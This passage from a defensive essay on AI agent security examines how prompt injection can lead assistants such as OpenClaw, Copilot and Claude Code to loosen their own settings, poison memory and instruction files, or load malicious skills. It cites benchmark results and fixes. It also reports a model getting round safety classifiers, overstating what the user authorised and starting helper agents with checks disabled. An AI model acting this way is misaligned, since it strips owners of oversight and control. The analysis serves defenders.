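| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

The chance that at least one attack has succeeded passes 50% after 693 hostile emails at the lower rate and after 24 at the higher rate. These counts exclude ordinary emails, and a small firm may receive very few hostile ones.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, in which a single attack through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6%. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing a hard one.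 For the same reason, sending Mara the same failed email again may achieve little. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

As Anthropic points out, an attacker can also send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. If the email works 0.1% of the time, the attacker can expect one success for every thousand assistants that read it. A success rate that seems negligible to Mara may therefore still make the attack worthwhile for the sender.

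### A rate and a condition

Training makes the model less likely to output a request to send an invoice to the fourth address, but it can't rule that out. The host software's check blocks every such request, even if the supplier's email causes the model to make one every time.

The condition holds only if the check meets Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, and programmers make mistakes. But a programmer can correct a mistake in the code that compares an address with a list, and the correction applies to every future email. Retraining a model after a successful attack gives it a new failure rate, which somebody has to measure.

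New versions of a model can also get worse in some respects. Fable 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic found that the same underlying model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced another version two months later. If Mara's limits are only in the prompt, how well they hold may change with each upgrade, while a list of three recipients in the host software stays the same.

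Moving a safeguard outside the model doesn't by itself make it a guarantee. Many of Anthropic's products scan tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. Claude Code, its coding assistant, can also use a classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into categories, to block tool calls that look dangerous. These safeguards run separately from the main model, but they also rely on judgements that are sometimes wrong. Suppose an attack gets past the model once in 1,000 attempts and past a classifier once in ten. If the failures were independent, it would get past both once in 10,000 attempts, but the real rate could be higher because a well-written lie might work on both. In the tests of Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat described, safeguards reduced the attack success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

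Rittenhouse and Johnson consider fail-safe defaults at the tool call the most important pattern in AI agent security. Help Net Security notes that refusing tool calls by default still works when the model misbehaves or the prompt contains hostile text.

### Limits that disappear without an attacker

A rule that exists only in the conversation can also fail when nobody is attacking. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task nearly fills that window, the host software may shorten the earlier part of the conversation by cutting text or having a model summarize it, and the rule can be lost.

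Suppose Mara asks her assistant to tidy an inbox of several thousand messages and adds, "Don't delete anything until I've agreed." After a few hundred messages, the host software replaces the start of the conversation with a summary. The summary records that the assistant is clearing out old mail and how far it has got, but leaves out Mara's condition. The model then sends a request to delete a batch of messages. Her condition is no longer in the text the model receives, so the model isn't disobeying her, and training it to put her words above a supplier's can't help.

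The host software could repeat the sentence in every request, which would solve this problem, but the model would still have to interpret and follow the sentence each time. A rule in the policy that deletion requires Mara's approval doesn't need to be in the model's text, because the host software looks it up whenever it receives a deletion request from the model.

Models sometimes cross a limit even while they still have the instructions that set it. In its internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions on use, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In some of them it overstated what the user had authorised. It also very rarely started helper agents with permission checks turned off. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the model's aim was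 to complete the user's task. An assistant that is trying to help can still misstate what its owner has permitted, so the host software shouldn't rely on the model to report those permissions.

### What training still decides

Training is still just as worthwhile, because a policy sets only the outer limits and the model makes every choice within them, including which of Mara's three recipients gets a confidential invoice. The host software won't detect that a supplier's email has slanted the assistant's summary of a dispute unless someone has written a rule for that. A model that gives strangers' instructions no authority is less likely to make these mistakes, which matters more when the permissions are broader.

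Good judgement also makes a strict policy easier to work with. A model that identifies the line about the fourth address as a supplier's claim won't keep sending Mara requests to approve it. Written instructions also help, because a model with the policy in its prompt can plan within it. When an email mentions the new auditor, a well-trained model can infer that the auditor probably needs an invoice, check whether the policy allows sending one, and request Mara's approval if it doesn't.

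## Keeping the assistant from changing its own settings

A list of recipients kept outside the prompt is usually stored in a file on the owner's computer or behind an interface that programs use to change that file. Many assistants have tools that write files, run commands or call interfaces. If any of those tools can change the list, a supplier's email could steer the model into adding the fourth address itself. The host software would still check every outgoing message, but against the altered list.

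In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) examined the code of the personal assistant OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026. They found that OpenClaw typically ran with all of its user's rights, and that its main session ran outside any sandbox by default. An attacker who steered the model through something it read could therefore, in theory, change OpenClaw's settings, or even its program code, and turn off its security features. They call this an "intrinsic byproduct of the agent's power to act as the user" rather than a passing bug.

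OpenClaw also gave the assistant a tool made for changing settings. Its developers redesigned that tool several times in 2026, and public security advisories record why.

### OpenClaw's configuration tool

The Gateway is the part of OpenClaw's host software that connects the model to messaging apps and holds the settings. In early 2026 it included a tool, also called `gateway`, that let the model change those settings, so an owner could ask for a change in a chat instead of editing a configuration file. The tool was available only in the owner's sessions.

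*OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, reports that in versions up to 2026.3.24, the assistant could, without the owner noticing, use the tool to switch off the rule that a person must approve its commands. OpenClaw's developers accepted this as a high-severity flaw and fixed it in version 2026.3.28.

By April, a guard on the tool blocked changes to a list of protected settings, but the list was incomplete. According to a second entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, published on 25 April, a model influenced by a prompt injection could still change the sandbox rules, enable plugins, and alter how the Gateway authenticated the people and programs connecting to it. These settings aren't permissions in the narrow sense, but changing any of them can have the same effect as changing a permission. For instance, turning off the sandbox can give a command access to files that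 the sandbox had blocked.

Version 2026.4.20 extended the list to cover these settings. It also blocked two indirect ways the model could have changed settings already on the list: overriding a setting for a single agent and editing one item inside a longer setting.

The longer list still had gaps. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), which the GitHub Advisory Database published ten days after the previous entry, attributes them to the developers maintaining the list by hand and not keeping up as the number of settings grew. The model could still change settings that affected command execution, network connections, credential forwarding and the operator's policy controls, and these changes could survive a restart.

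Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones. The assistant could now change a few prompt and model settings, as well as whether people in a group chat have to mention it before it answers. The guard rejected every other change.

The tool later lost its ability to write settings. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, as it stood in autumn 2026, describes a `gateway` tool that can read settings, restart the Gateway and start updates the owner has requested, but has no action for changing the configuration. The tool is still restricted to the owner, partly because the settings can contain secrets.

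To change a setting, an assistant now passes a request to a second, built-in agent. That agent can act only through typed operations, each with a fixed form, such as "install this plugin" or "set this named value". The fixed form lets the host software validate each operation and show a person exactly what it would change.

In an earlier edition of its documentation, OpenClaw required a person to approve each of these delegated changes on a separate operator page, and a "yes" in the chat had no effect. Some settings, including stored secrets and the definitions of model providers, were off limits even with approval. The newer edition drops the list of off-limits settings and makes approval depend on the permissions of the session requesting the change. A restricted session still needs a person's approval, which the owner can now give in the chat with a button or an exact command. A session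 with "Full Access" applies permitted changes without a person's approval.

### What Full Access gives back

In Full Access mode, commands run without review, and the assistant can reach any file unless a sandbox or workspace limit applies. An owner with administrator rights can select this mode. OpenClaw also infers it when the settings already let the assistant run any command on the Gateway's computer. OpenClaw's default settings are close to this, so an owner who has never opened the permissions menu may already have Full Access.

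In this mode the model can again make lasting changes to its own policy. The changes go through a tidier route than before, but a stranger's email can still prompt them. In the formula for policy changes, the host software accepts an event from the model as if the owner had issued it.

The inferred version is defensible because an assistant that can run any command could often edit the settings file directly, so asking the owner about the same change on the official route would add little protection. That argument doesn't apply when the owner explicitly selects Full Access. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* warns that this choice can authorise changes that lead to code running on the computer, even when the owner has denied the assistant its command and file-editing tools. Suppose Mara has denied both tools and later picks Full Access because she is tired of being asked. The assistant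 may then be able to install a plugin that can run commands, even though it still can't run them itself.

OpenClaw has a setting, `autoApproveChanges`, that restores human approval for delegated changes even under Full Access. The model can't approve its own request to loosen that setting. But the setting only protects against changes made through requests, and it is stored in the same configuration it protects. If the assistant's file tools can reach the configuration file, the model may be able to change it without making a request, so the file needs other defences.

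OpenClaw also keeps a history of settings changes and detects direct edits to the settings file, even those made while the Gateway was off. This helps an owner find out what happened, but OpenClaw stores the history in the same folder as the rest of its state, so an assistant with write access to the whole folder could probably alter the history too.

OpenClaw recommends denying the `gateway` tool by default for any agent that handles untrusted content, along with the tools for scheduling jobs and for starting or messaging other sessions. Mara's assistant reads strangers' email all day, so this advice applies to it.

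### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

The April repairs failed for a reason that has little to do with AI. Let *S* be the set of all settings, *D* the forbidden list and *A* the permitted list. With a forbidden list, the assistant can change

*S* ∖ *D*

which means every setting that isn't on the list. With a permitted list, it can change only

*S* ∩ *A*

Suppose a new release adds ten settings to *S* and nobody updates either list. The assistant can then change all ten under the forbidden list, which fails open, but none under the permitted list, which fails closed.

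OpenClaw grows quickly, and its notes for one release list 1,245 merged proposals and 232 contributors. A list of forbidden settings stays complete only if everyone who adds a sensitive setting knows that the list exists and recognises that the setting belongs on it. If a contributor forgets about a list of permitted settings, the assistant just can't change the new setting, and Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice that kind of mistake soon.

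A permitted list can still fail if an entry allows more than its name suggests. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues tested a company's assistant for fixing software bugs, which could run only commands on a permitted list. Several of those commands had little-known features for starting other programs, and the testers used them to run any program they chose. The assistant also had a forbidden list, but skipped it whenever a command matched the permitted list.

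The same caution applies to OpenClaw's short list. Changing the model setting to a weaker model could make the assistant easier to deceive. Prompt settings could matter even more because they can shape how the assistant behaves in later sessions.

Permitted lists also require more of the owner. In OpenClaw, Eykholt and colleagues found policies at the global, agent, session and tool levels, with complex rules about which takes precedence. They warn that owners may loosen protections to get work done, or write a policy that differs from what they meant. An audit that checks for known bad settings may miss such an unintended policy, because each setting can look fine by itself.

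### An owner's session is not the owner

OpenClaw reserved its configuration tool for the owner, but the check only identified whose session the request came from. When Mara asks her assistant to sort the inbox, the session remains hers after the model reads a supplier's email. If the email prompted the model to request a settings change, the request would pass the check even though Mara never asked for it. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, because it had permission to write to the folder that held the billing file.

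The advisory behind version 2026.4.23 deals with this directly. It keeps the severity at high even though only the owner's sessions could use the tool, because the model is "not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's security model. The owner-only rule is still useful for keeping other members of a group chat away from the settings. It just can't tell the owner's wishes from text that the owner's assistant has read. (Stolen owner credentials are a separate problem.)

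The restriction also has to apply on every route to the same settings. OpenClaw had two flaws of this kind in March:

- *CVE-2026-32976*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, covers versions before 2026.3.11. Someone with authorised access on one messaging account could use chat commands to change protected settings belonging to another account.
- Until version 2026.3.24, according to the GitHub Advisory Database, a connected program with ordinary write access could use a chat command to change who was allowed to contact the assistant. The direct route reserved that change for administrators.

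In both cases the developers had written the right rule and one path went around it, which is a failure of complete mediation.

One way to fix the owner-only rule is to process the owner's commands without a model. OpenClaw does this in its rescue mode, which lets an owner repair a broken installation from a messaging app. The owner types an exact command in a private chat, and fixed rules interpret it without passing it to a model. The owner then confirms any lasting change with a second command. But the owner has to know the commands, because rescue mode rejects ordinary sentences.

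### Coding assistants that could edit their own approvals

This problem is harder for coding assistants because their job is to write files and run commands, and the settings that limit them are often files on the same computer. Security researchers found related flaws in three well-known products.

GitHub Copilot could edit the file that determined whether it had to ask its user before acting. Text that Copilot read could therefore lead it to turn off the approval requirement, as Willison (2025) explains in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists the flaw as fixed in version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022, a Microsoft programming tool. Microsoft made the agent in VS Code, its other editor, ask before editing sensitive files, as *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) describes.

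Amp, a coding assistant from Sourcegraph, could add commands to the list of those it could run without approval. Its settings were stored outside the project folder, which is usually a sensible precaution because most coding assistants can write only inside that folder. The precaution failed because Amp could write outside the folder without asking. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within days of learning about it in July 2025.

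In Kiro, made by AWS, the file-writing tool could change files containing tasks that the editor runs automatically when someone opens a folder. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) attributes the flaw to insufficient restrictions on that tool and gives version 0.11 as the fix. The editor would run the tasks without the assistant having to request a command, even though the files weren't a list of permissions. A rule that protects the file called "settings" therefore also has to cover any file whose contents another program will run or apply, including the settings that come with some project folders.

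Microsoft's fix for VS Code still lets the agent edit settings but asks the owner to approve the change. This is useful because programmers often want help with configuration files. But the owner can turn these prompts off, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that global auto-approval removes confirmation prompts in every workspace.

Users who review changes afterwards could also miss a settings change if they rely on VS Code's list of the agent's edits. The list lets them keep or undo each edit, but it leaves out changes made through terminal commands or scripts, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*.

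### Two assistants on one computer

Locking each assistant out of its own settings isn't enough when several share a computer. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in 2025 that one coding assistant could change another's configuration, and named the problem cross-agent privilege escalation. Willison gives GitHub Copilot and Claude Code as an example. A prompt injection in the first assistant could loosen the second's restrictions, and the second could then loosen the first's.

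In the access matrix, *n* assistants on a computer have *n* policies, so there are *n*² cells in which an assistant might have the right to change a policy. If every developer locks only its own product out of its own settings, that empties *n* cells and leaves *n*² − *n* in which one assistant might have the right to change another's policy. With two assistants there are two such cells to check, and with five there are twenty.

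No developer can easily close the remaining gaps alone. Copilot's developers could add Claude Code's settings to a list of protected files, but the list would be out of date as soon as someone released a new assistant. Rehberger concludes that these tools need better isolation and safer defaults. Willison has resolved to start running them in a locked-down container, a closed-off environment with its own view of the file system.

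### Putting the settings out of reach

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether the assistant asks before an action, from sandboxes and other isolation, which determine what the action can reach once it runs. An owner needs isolation to protect the settings of an assistant that may be acting on a stranger's instructions. There are four main ways to provide it.

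The simplest way to keep an assistant from changing its own settings is to remove any tool that can change them. This works regardless of which user account the assistant runs under, but it is less convenient, because the owner has to open a settings page instead of asking in the chat. It also fails if a general-purpose tool can reach the settings. OpenClaw's documentation warns against giving file tools access to a broad area such as the whole home directory, because that can expose the folder where OpenClaw keeps its own settings. A tool that runs arbitrary commands leaves an even larger gap.

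**File ownership.** An operating system records which user account owns each file and which accounts may change it. If Mara's account owns the settings file and the assistant runs under her account, marking the file "read-only" achieves little, because a program running as Mara can usually remove the mark. The file has to belong to a different account, such as the computer's administrator. So does the folder that contains it, or the assistant may be able to replace the whole file. The program that reads and enforces the settings needs the same protection, because otherwise the assistant could rewrite it to ignore them.

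The drawback is that Mara has to enter an administrator password whenever she changes a permission, or the settings page needs a small privileged program to save her changes. File ownership therefore suits an employer's limits better than an owner's daily preferences, since the limits change less often. GitHub (2026) lets companies deliver Copilot's configuration through their device-management systems, or through a managed file on computers that aren't enrolled in one. File ownership fails on a computer where the assistant can act as the administrator without a password. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a compromised session on such a computer could even change users' passwords.

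Eykholt and colleagues recommend running agents in containers under service accounts with few rights, with mandatory access control in the operating system as a further barrier. Giving each assistant its own account also lets the operating system stop one assistant from writing to another's files. A separate machine offers stronger protection, because a mistake in one computer's file permissions doesn't expose files on another.

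The boundary's location matters as much as its strength. OpenClaw can run the whole Gateway inside a container, or run the Gateway on the computer with only its tools in a sandbox. The container protects the rest of Mara's computer but leaves the settings inside with the assistant. Sandboxing the tools can keep them away from the settings. A spare laptop has the same limitation as the container if it holds both the assistant and its settings. Plugins need particular care because OpenClaw runs them inside the Gateway, on the same side of the boundary as the settings.

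This remedy takes the most effort. Mara would have to share each folder the assistant needs and keep a second account or computer up to date. She would also have to resist sharing her whole home directory when the assistant couldn't reach a file.

With a **read-only mount**, the host software makes a folder visible inside the assistant's sandbox but not writable, so the assistant can read its policy but can't change it. OpenClaw offers this for the assistant's working folder, and in that mode it also disables the tools for writing and editing files. The assistant then can't save its work there, so an owner who wants drafts or reports has to provide a second, writable folder. Passwords and access keys belong in a separate store, because the assistant can still read anything in the settings file.

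Extra folders that an owner mounts can undo the protection. OpenClaw checks them against a list of blocked locations, including system folders and several places where programs keep credentials. It also follows links, so a link with a harmless-looking name can't lead to a blocked folder. But this is another blocklist, and the documented locations don't include OpenClaw's own settings folder, so an owner should leave that folder out of any writable mount.

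These remedies block different routes, so the ones an owner needs depend on the assistant's tools. Mara's assistant searches and sends mail, so she can easily do without the configuration tool and the tools for writing arbitrary files and running commands. The model then has no way to change the list of recipients. A programmer can't give up file-writing and commands as easily, and needs a sandbox enforced by the operating system. The programmer also needs to remove the configuration tool or make it require a person's approval, because the host software runs that tool outside the sandbox.

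## Files, memories and tool descriptions that act as settings

Locking the settings file keeps the assistant from changing it, but host software also loads configuration from other places. A project folder downloaded from the internet can contain its own settings file. A web page the assistant read last month may have left a sentence in its memory. Both arrive as content, and the host software later loads them as configuration. A stranger who can write to the folder or the web page may therefore not need to touch any protected file.

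If the host software enforces the stranger's material, as with a rule allowing a command, the material can grant a permission outright. If only the model reads it, it is a standing instruction, which can steer the assistant in every session but can't grant anything. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the program enforces the permission rules, while an instruction file called CLAUDE.md shapes what the model tries to do without changing what the program allows.

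In the formula for policy changes, the next policy depends only on the present one and on what the owner or administrator does. Standing instructions usually follow a looser rule. If *M*ₙ is the standing text after *n* steps, *u* is an owner event and *x* is content the assistant has read, then

*M*ₙ₊₁ = *G*(*M*ₙ, *u*ₙ₊₁, *x*ₙ₊₁)

The host software still checks each action against *P*, so *M* can't widen the policy. But an email that Mara's assistant reads in January can now influence what it does in June, even if she deleted the email in February.

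### Settings that arrive with a project

Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, a shared folder with a record of every change. Claude Code reads a settings file from the project folder, and anyone who can change the repository can write that file. Teams share it so that everyone who copies the repository gets the same permissions, plugins and hooks (scripts that the host software runs at set points in a session). Claude Code reads the file when a session starts, then watches it and applies most edits immediately.

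To guard this file, Anthropic makes rules that deny an action or require asking the user take effect immediately, while rules that allow an action take effect only after the user has said that they trust the folder. This follows the "⊆" version of the formula, in which untrusted content may narrow the policy but never widen it. Claude Code ignores some values from project files even after the user trusts the folder. Since version 2.1.257, for instance, no project file can turn on the mode that bypasses permissions.

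A second file in the same folder holds the user's own choices, such as "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code applies this file's allow rules without the trust step unless the repository tracks changes to the file, because someone else could have supplied a tracked file. Tracking is only a rough indication of who wrote a setting, but it is easy to check.

OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, ignores a project's settings until the user trusts the project. Even then, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, it ignores nine configuration keys, including those that could redirect credentials or run notification commands. The keys for approvals and sandboxing aren't among the nine, so a trusted project can apparently loosen both. This list, too, names only what is forbidden, so it has the same weakness that OpenClaw's developers ran into.

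### One answer for a whole folder

Both products rely on the user's answer to a question such as "Do you trust the files in this folder?", which ordinary code editors also display. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* explains that a project's task definitions are part of its shared code, so anyone who copies the project could unknowingly run a malicious task.

A trust prompt gives no protection if the host software uses the folder's contents before the owner answers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's advisory about a bug that could let Claude Code run a project's code before the user had accepted the trust prompt, if the user started it in an untrusted folder. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists version 1.0.111 as the fix. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) describes a later flaw in which Claude Code took its permission mode from files that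 included the project's own settings before determining whether to show the prompt. In general, nothing in a folder should affect the host software's behaviour until the owner has decided whether to trust that folder.

Even if the question comes at the right time, one answer covers every setting in the folder, including those the owner has never opened, and can also cover settings that a colleague adds next month. Anthropic had to reword its prompt in 2025 because the old wording hadn't made clear that "yes" let Claude Code execute files in the folder without asking again (GitLab, *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6*, 2025). A programmer who has just downloaded a project wants to start work, and the question alone gives little reason to refuse.

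Google's Gemini CLI, another coding assistant, can tell the owner more about a folder before they decide whether to trust it. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a scan that runs first, after which the dialog lists the commands, hooks, skills, outside tool servers and changed settings in the folder. It flags dangerous ones, such as a setting that turns off the sandbox. However, the feature is off by default. The dialog also offers to trust the parent folder, which covers every project inside it.

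Codex requires a narrower approval for hooks. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, the user has to review and trust each hook's exact definition, unless an administrator manages the hook. Codex stores a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, and skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. A hook that a colleague adds next month therefore won't run without review. But a hook's definition often just names a script to run, so a hash of the definition alone wouldn't reveal a change inside the script.

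### Instruction files

Instruction files contain ordinary prose, such as "run the tests before saving". CLAUDE.md is Claude Code's own format, while several coding assistants read a similar file called AGENTS.md, so one sentence in AGENTS.md can steer several products. The owner, a team or an administrator can write these files. In a shared project, anyone whose changes the team accepts can write them too.

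Claude Code loads the instruction files in the current folder and every folder above it when a session starts. It loads those in subfolders only when the model opens a file there. Anthropic calls the text "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't promise that the model will follow it.

If a stranger added a line about the fourth address to an instruction file for Mara's assistant, the host software would still block anything sent there. But a line telling the assistant to send payroll questions to the tax adviser would work, because Mara has already permitted mail to that person. When Claude Code shortens a long conversation, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, so a stranger's instruction in that file would stay in effect. Mara's condition about not deleting messages would also have survived if she had put it in such a file.

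Coding assistants guard these files to different degrees. An instruction file can import text from elsewhere, and Claude Code requires approval once per project before loading imports from outside the working folder. Bob, IBM's coding assistant, is stricter. IBM's *Workspace trust* states that Bob doesn't read a project's AGENTS.md or load the project's skills until the owner trusts the folder.

### Long-term memory

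The locks described for settings files don't suit memory, because the assistant has to write to it. Claude Code's automatic memory is on by default in local sessions. The model decides what to save, such as the user's preferences, corrections and current deadlines. Claude Code loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file into every conversation, and the model opens the detailed notes when it needs them.

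Only the model and the owner can write the notes directly, but anyone whose text the model reads may write to them indirectly. Suppose Mara's assistant reads the supplier's email and saves the note "Invoices also go to the fourth address (pre-approved)". The supplier's claim now looks like something Mara said. Claude Code records each note's type and when the model last wrote it, but neither field identifies who supplied the fact.

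The owner can open and delete the notes, and Claude Code displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when it writes some. That message is easy to ignore and shows only the number of notes, not their contents.

### Skills and tool descriptions

A skill is a package that teaches an assistant to do a particular job, such as editing Word documents. It can contain written instructions, scripts and data, so it may both steer the model and supply code that runs with the assistant's permissions. In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the number of available skills at more than 1.4 million. Of the 1,260 they examined from one marketplace, 62% contained instructions for the assistant to take a specific action on a resource, such as a file or an outside service.

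Anyone can publish a skill. The host software typically shows the model a list of skill names and descriptions, and the model loads a skill when it seems relevant. OpenClaw can refresh this list mid-session when a skill file changes. It advises owners to treat skill folders as trusted code, and owners can set up their own program to allow, block or warn about each installation. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mentions skills on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, that disguised credential theft as a routine setup step.

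Many assistants connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The server that offers the tools sends their names, descriptions and input formats, and the model uses this text to choose among them. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) found in *ETDI* that the standard at that time gave the assistant no way to verify who had written a description, so a malicious tool could copy a trusted tool's name and description. A provider could also change a tool after the owner had approved it, which they call a rug pull. In their example, a tool that fetches desktop wallpaper later starts reading the owner's documents, under the same name and version number.

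### Planting text and acting on it

Li and colleagues measured how often attacks through this kind of persistent material succeed. Their system, AutoRedClaw, generates test cases automatically and divides an attack into two stages. In the planting tests, the assistant starts with nothing hostile in place and meets hostile text in an email, web page or file while doing an ordinary task. The attack succeeds if the text ends up in an instruction file or memory, or if the assistant installs a malicious skill. In the acting tests, the text is already in place, and the attack succeeds if the assistant carries out the harmful instructions.

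The benchmark has 150 cases for each stage, plus 30 in which the attack takes effect within a single session. Li and colleagues ran it on seven assistants with four models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Not every assistant ran with every model, so the table averages each assistant's success rates across the models it was tested with.

| Assistant | Models tested | Text planted | Planted text acted on |
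|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 4 | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| Nanobot | 4 | 64.2% | 73.5% |
| Codex | 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| NemoClaw | 3 | 56.2% | 50.9% |
| ZeroClaw | 4 | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Code | 1 | 26.7% | 21.7% |
| SeClaw | 4 | 13.0% | 10.5% |

These rates are too high to serve as estimates for an average attack, because Li and colleagues kept only cases that had worked in a trial run with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of 1,500 generated samples, about 20% of the planting samples and 46% of the acting samples passed. The four models tested are also older than today's best. Because the acting tests start with the text already in place, the study doesn't measure how often one attack succeeds at both stages. But planted text can take effect in any session that loads it, so even a low rate per session can matter.

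The comparisons within the study are more informative. Attacks succeeded no more than 1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two older benchmarks that Li and colleagues also ran, so a good score on those tests is weak evidence that a model resists attacks through persistent material. The host software also made a large difference. With GPT-5.4 running in both, planting succeeded 64.7% of the time in OpenClaw and 9.3% in SeClaw, which its developers designed for security. But SeClaw completed only 39.3% of the ordinary tasks in those tests, compared with 76.0% for OpenClaw, so part of its advantage may come from completing fewer tasks.

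The attacks' success also depended on which file they targeted. SOUL.md, which describes the assistant's personality and limits, was the easiest to plant text in, and attempts succeeded 42.7% of the time on average. Text already in AGENTS.md was the most likely to cause harm, at 50.9%. Li and colleagues suggest this is because assistants treat SOUL.md as less sensitive and give AGENTS.md more authority. A developer who protects only AGENTS.md would therefore leave SOUL.md open to attack, even though it is easier to plant text there.

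### Recording where material came from

Zhou and Zhang point out that a system has to track where content came from to keep the content from acquiring authority. For memory, this means recording who supplied each note. The host software has to keep that record, because a deceived model could write a false one.

Under Biba's low-water mark, each note would get the label of the least trusted material the model had read in that session, which for Mara's assistant would nearly always be strangers' mail. To avoid this, the host software could save Mara's own words when she types "remember that", without having the model rewrite them.

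The labels would do little if the host software only showed them to the model, given what Ye and colleagues found about source labels. They are more useful to the host software itself, which could keep notes from outside sources out of any session that can make payments. They would also help Mara, who would learn far more from a notice that quotes the new sentence and gives its source, "from a supplier's email", than from "Saved 2 memories". Instruction files change less often than memory, so an owner could reasonably review every change to them before it takes effect.

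Bhatt and colleagues propose signed, versioned tool definitions. The provider signs the tool's description, input format and list of required permissions with a private key. The assistant's software checks the signature against the provider's public key, then stores the version and a hash of the content the owner approved. If either changes, the software asks the owner for approval again, even if the provider kept the old version number.

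An impostor can't forge the signature without the provider's key. The proposal is weaker against the provider, because the tool runs on the provider's server. The definition can include a hash of the server's interface, which would expose a change in what the tool accepts and returns. But the provider can change the wallpaper tool's code without changing its interface, and the signed definition would stay valid. Only a limit on what the tool can access would keep it away from the documents.

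The host software can check skills more closely when they run on the owner's computer, because it has the files. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposes ClosureBound, a system that ties a permission to the exact version of a skill and of everything the skill depends on, directly or indirectly. It checks this both when the skill loads and when it acts. This would catch a change inside a script, which a fingerprint of a hook's definition would miss.

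### Declaring what a skill may do

A skill that provably hasn't changed can still be unsafe. Pan and colleagues built SkillGuard, which requires each skill to come with a manifest listing the capabilities it needs, much as Android apps declare their permissions. The host software compares each tool call with that list. In one test, the manifest of a skill for editing Word documents listed reading files but not posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocked an attacker's addition that tried to send the document to an outside server.

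Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills with malicious additions on three coding assistants, each running a small model. Attacks disguised as part of the skill's normal work succeeded in 35.3% of runs without SkillGuard and 20.7% with it. For blunt attacks, the rate fell from 36.7% to 18.0%. Two of the assistants completed as many ordinary tasks with SkillGuard as without it, but Codex's completion rate fell from 97.6% to 78.0%.

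So more than half of the successful attacks in the disguised group still worked. Pan and colleagues call for more specific permissions, especially lists of allowed values for the riskiest ones. A skill that legitimately posts to one website shouldn't be able to post to every website, just as Mara's permission to send mail is limited to three named recipients.

The test conditions made SkillGuard look worse in one respect, because the software approved every request that a manifest had declared, whereas a real owner might have refused some. But they also made it look better, because the researchers wrote the manifests themselves, from the harmless versions of the skills. A malicious author could declare web access for a document editor, and the owner would have to notice that the editor doesn't need it. SkillGuard also relies on a small AI agent's judgement to work out what a shell command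 or script will do, though it blocks the command if the analysis fails.

### Adapting without asking

All these guards make assistants somewhat less convenient, and the material they restrict is popular because it saves people from answering questions. A new team member can copy a repository and have an assistant that already has instructions for running the tests. With memory, Mara doesn't have to correct the same mistake every week. If her assistant asked before saving each note, she would probably start approving them without reading them.

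Most of this convenience doesn't need any new permission. Mara's assistant can learn that invoices with a tax question go to the tax adviser, and can save that without asking, because all three recipients are already on her list. A project can also add prohibitions that take effect immediately, as Claude Code allows. The owner needs to approve a change only when outside material would allow something new, such as running a project's test command without confirmation. A programmer who opens a few new projects a month would have to answer a few more questions, each of which can show the exact command.

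This division works well when the policy is narrow, but poorly when the assistant may run any command on its owner's computer, because the policy then permits almost everything an attacker could request in planted text. An owner who gives an assistant that much freedom should be as cautious with a stranger's AGENTS.md as with a stranger's settings file.

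## Recognising the owner and the administrator

Trust prompts, settings pages and approvals all depend on the owner's answer, so the host software must verify that the answer came from the owner. The formula for policy changes assumes that every change is a genuine event from the owner or administrator. A stranger who can forge such an event can change the policy without deceiving the model.

The software has to authenticate the sender, which means establishing who they are, and then check whether that person may give the command.

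### From a login to a command

In OpenClaw, both checks happen in the Gateway, which OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* calls the "single control plane". The owner's browser, phone app and command-line program all connect to it. By default the Gateway refuses any connection without a valid credential, and the setup program generates a token to serve as that credential.

A phone or browser also has its own cryptographic key. When a new device tries to connect, the Gateway normally holds the connection request until somebody with sufficient rights approves it, then records the device's rights. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* explains that a device that later requests broader rights needs a new approval.

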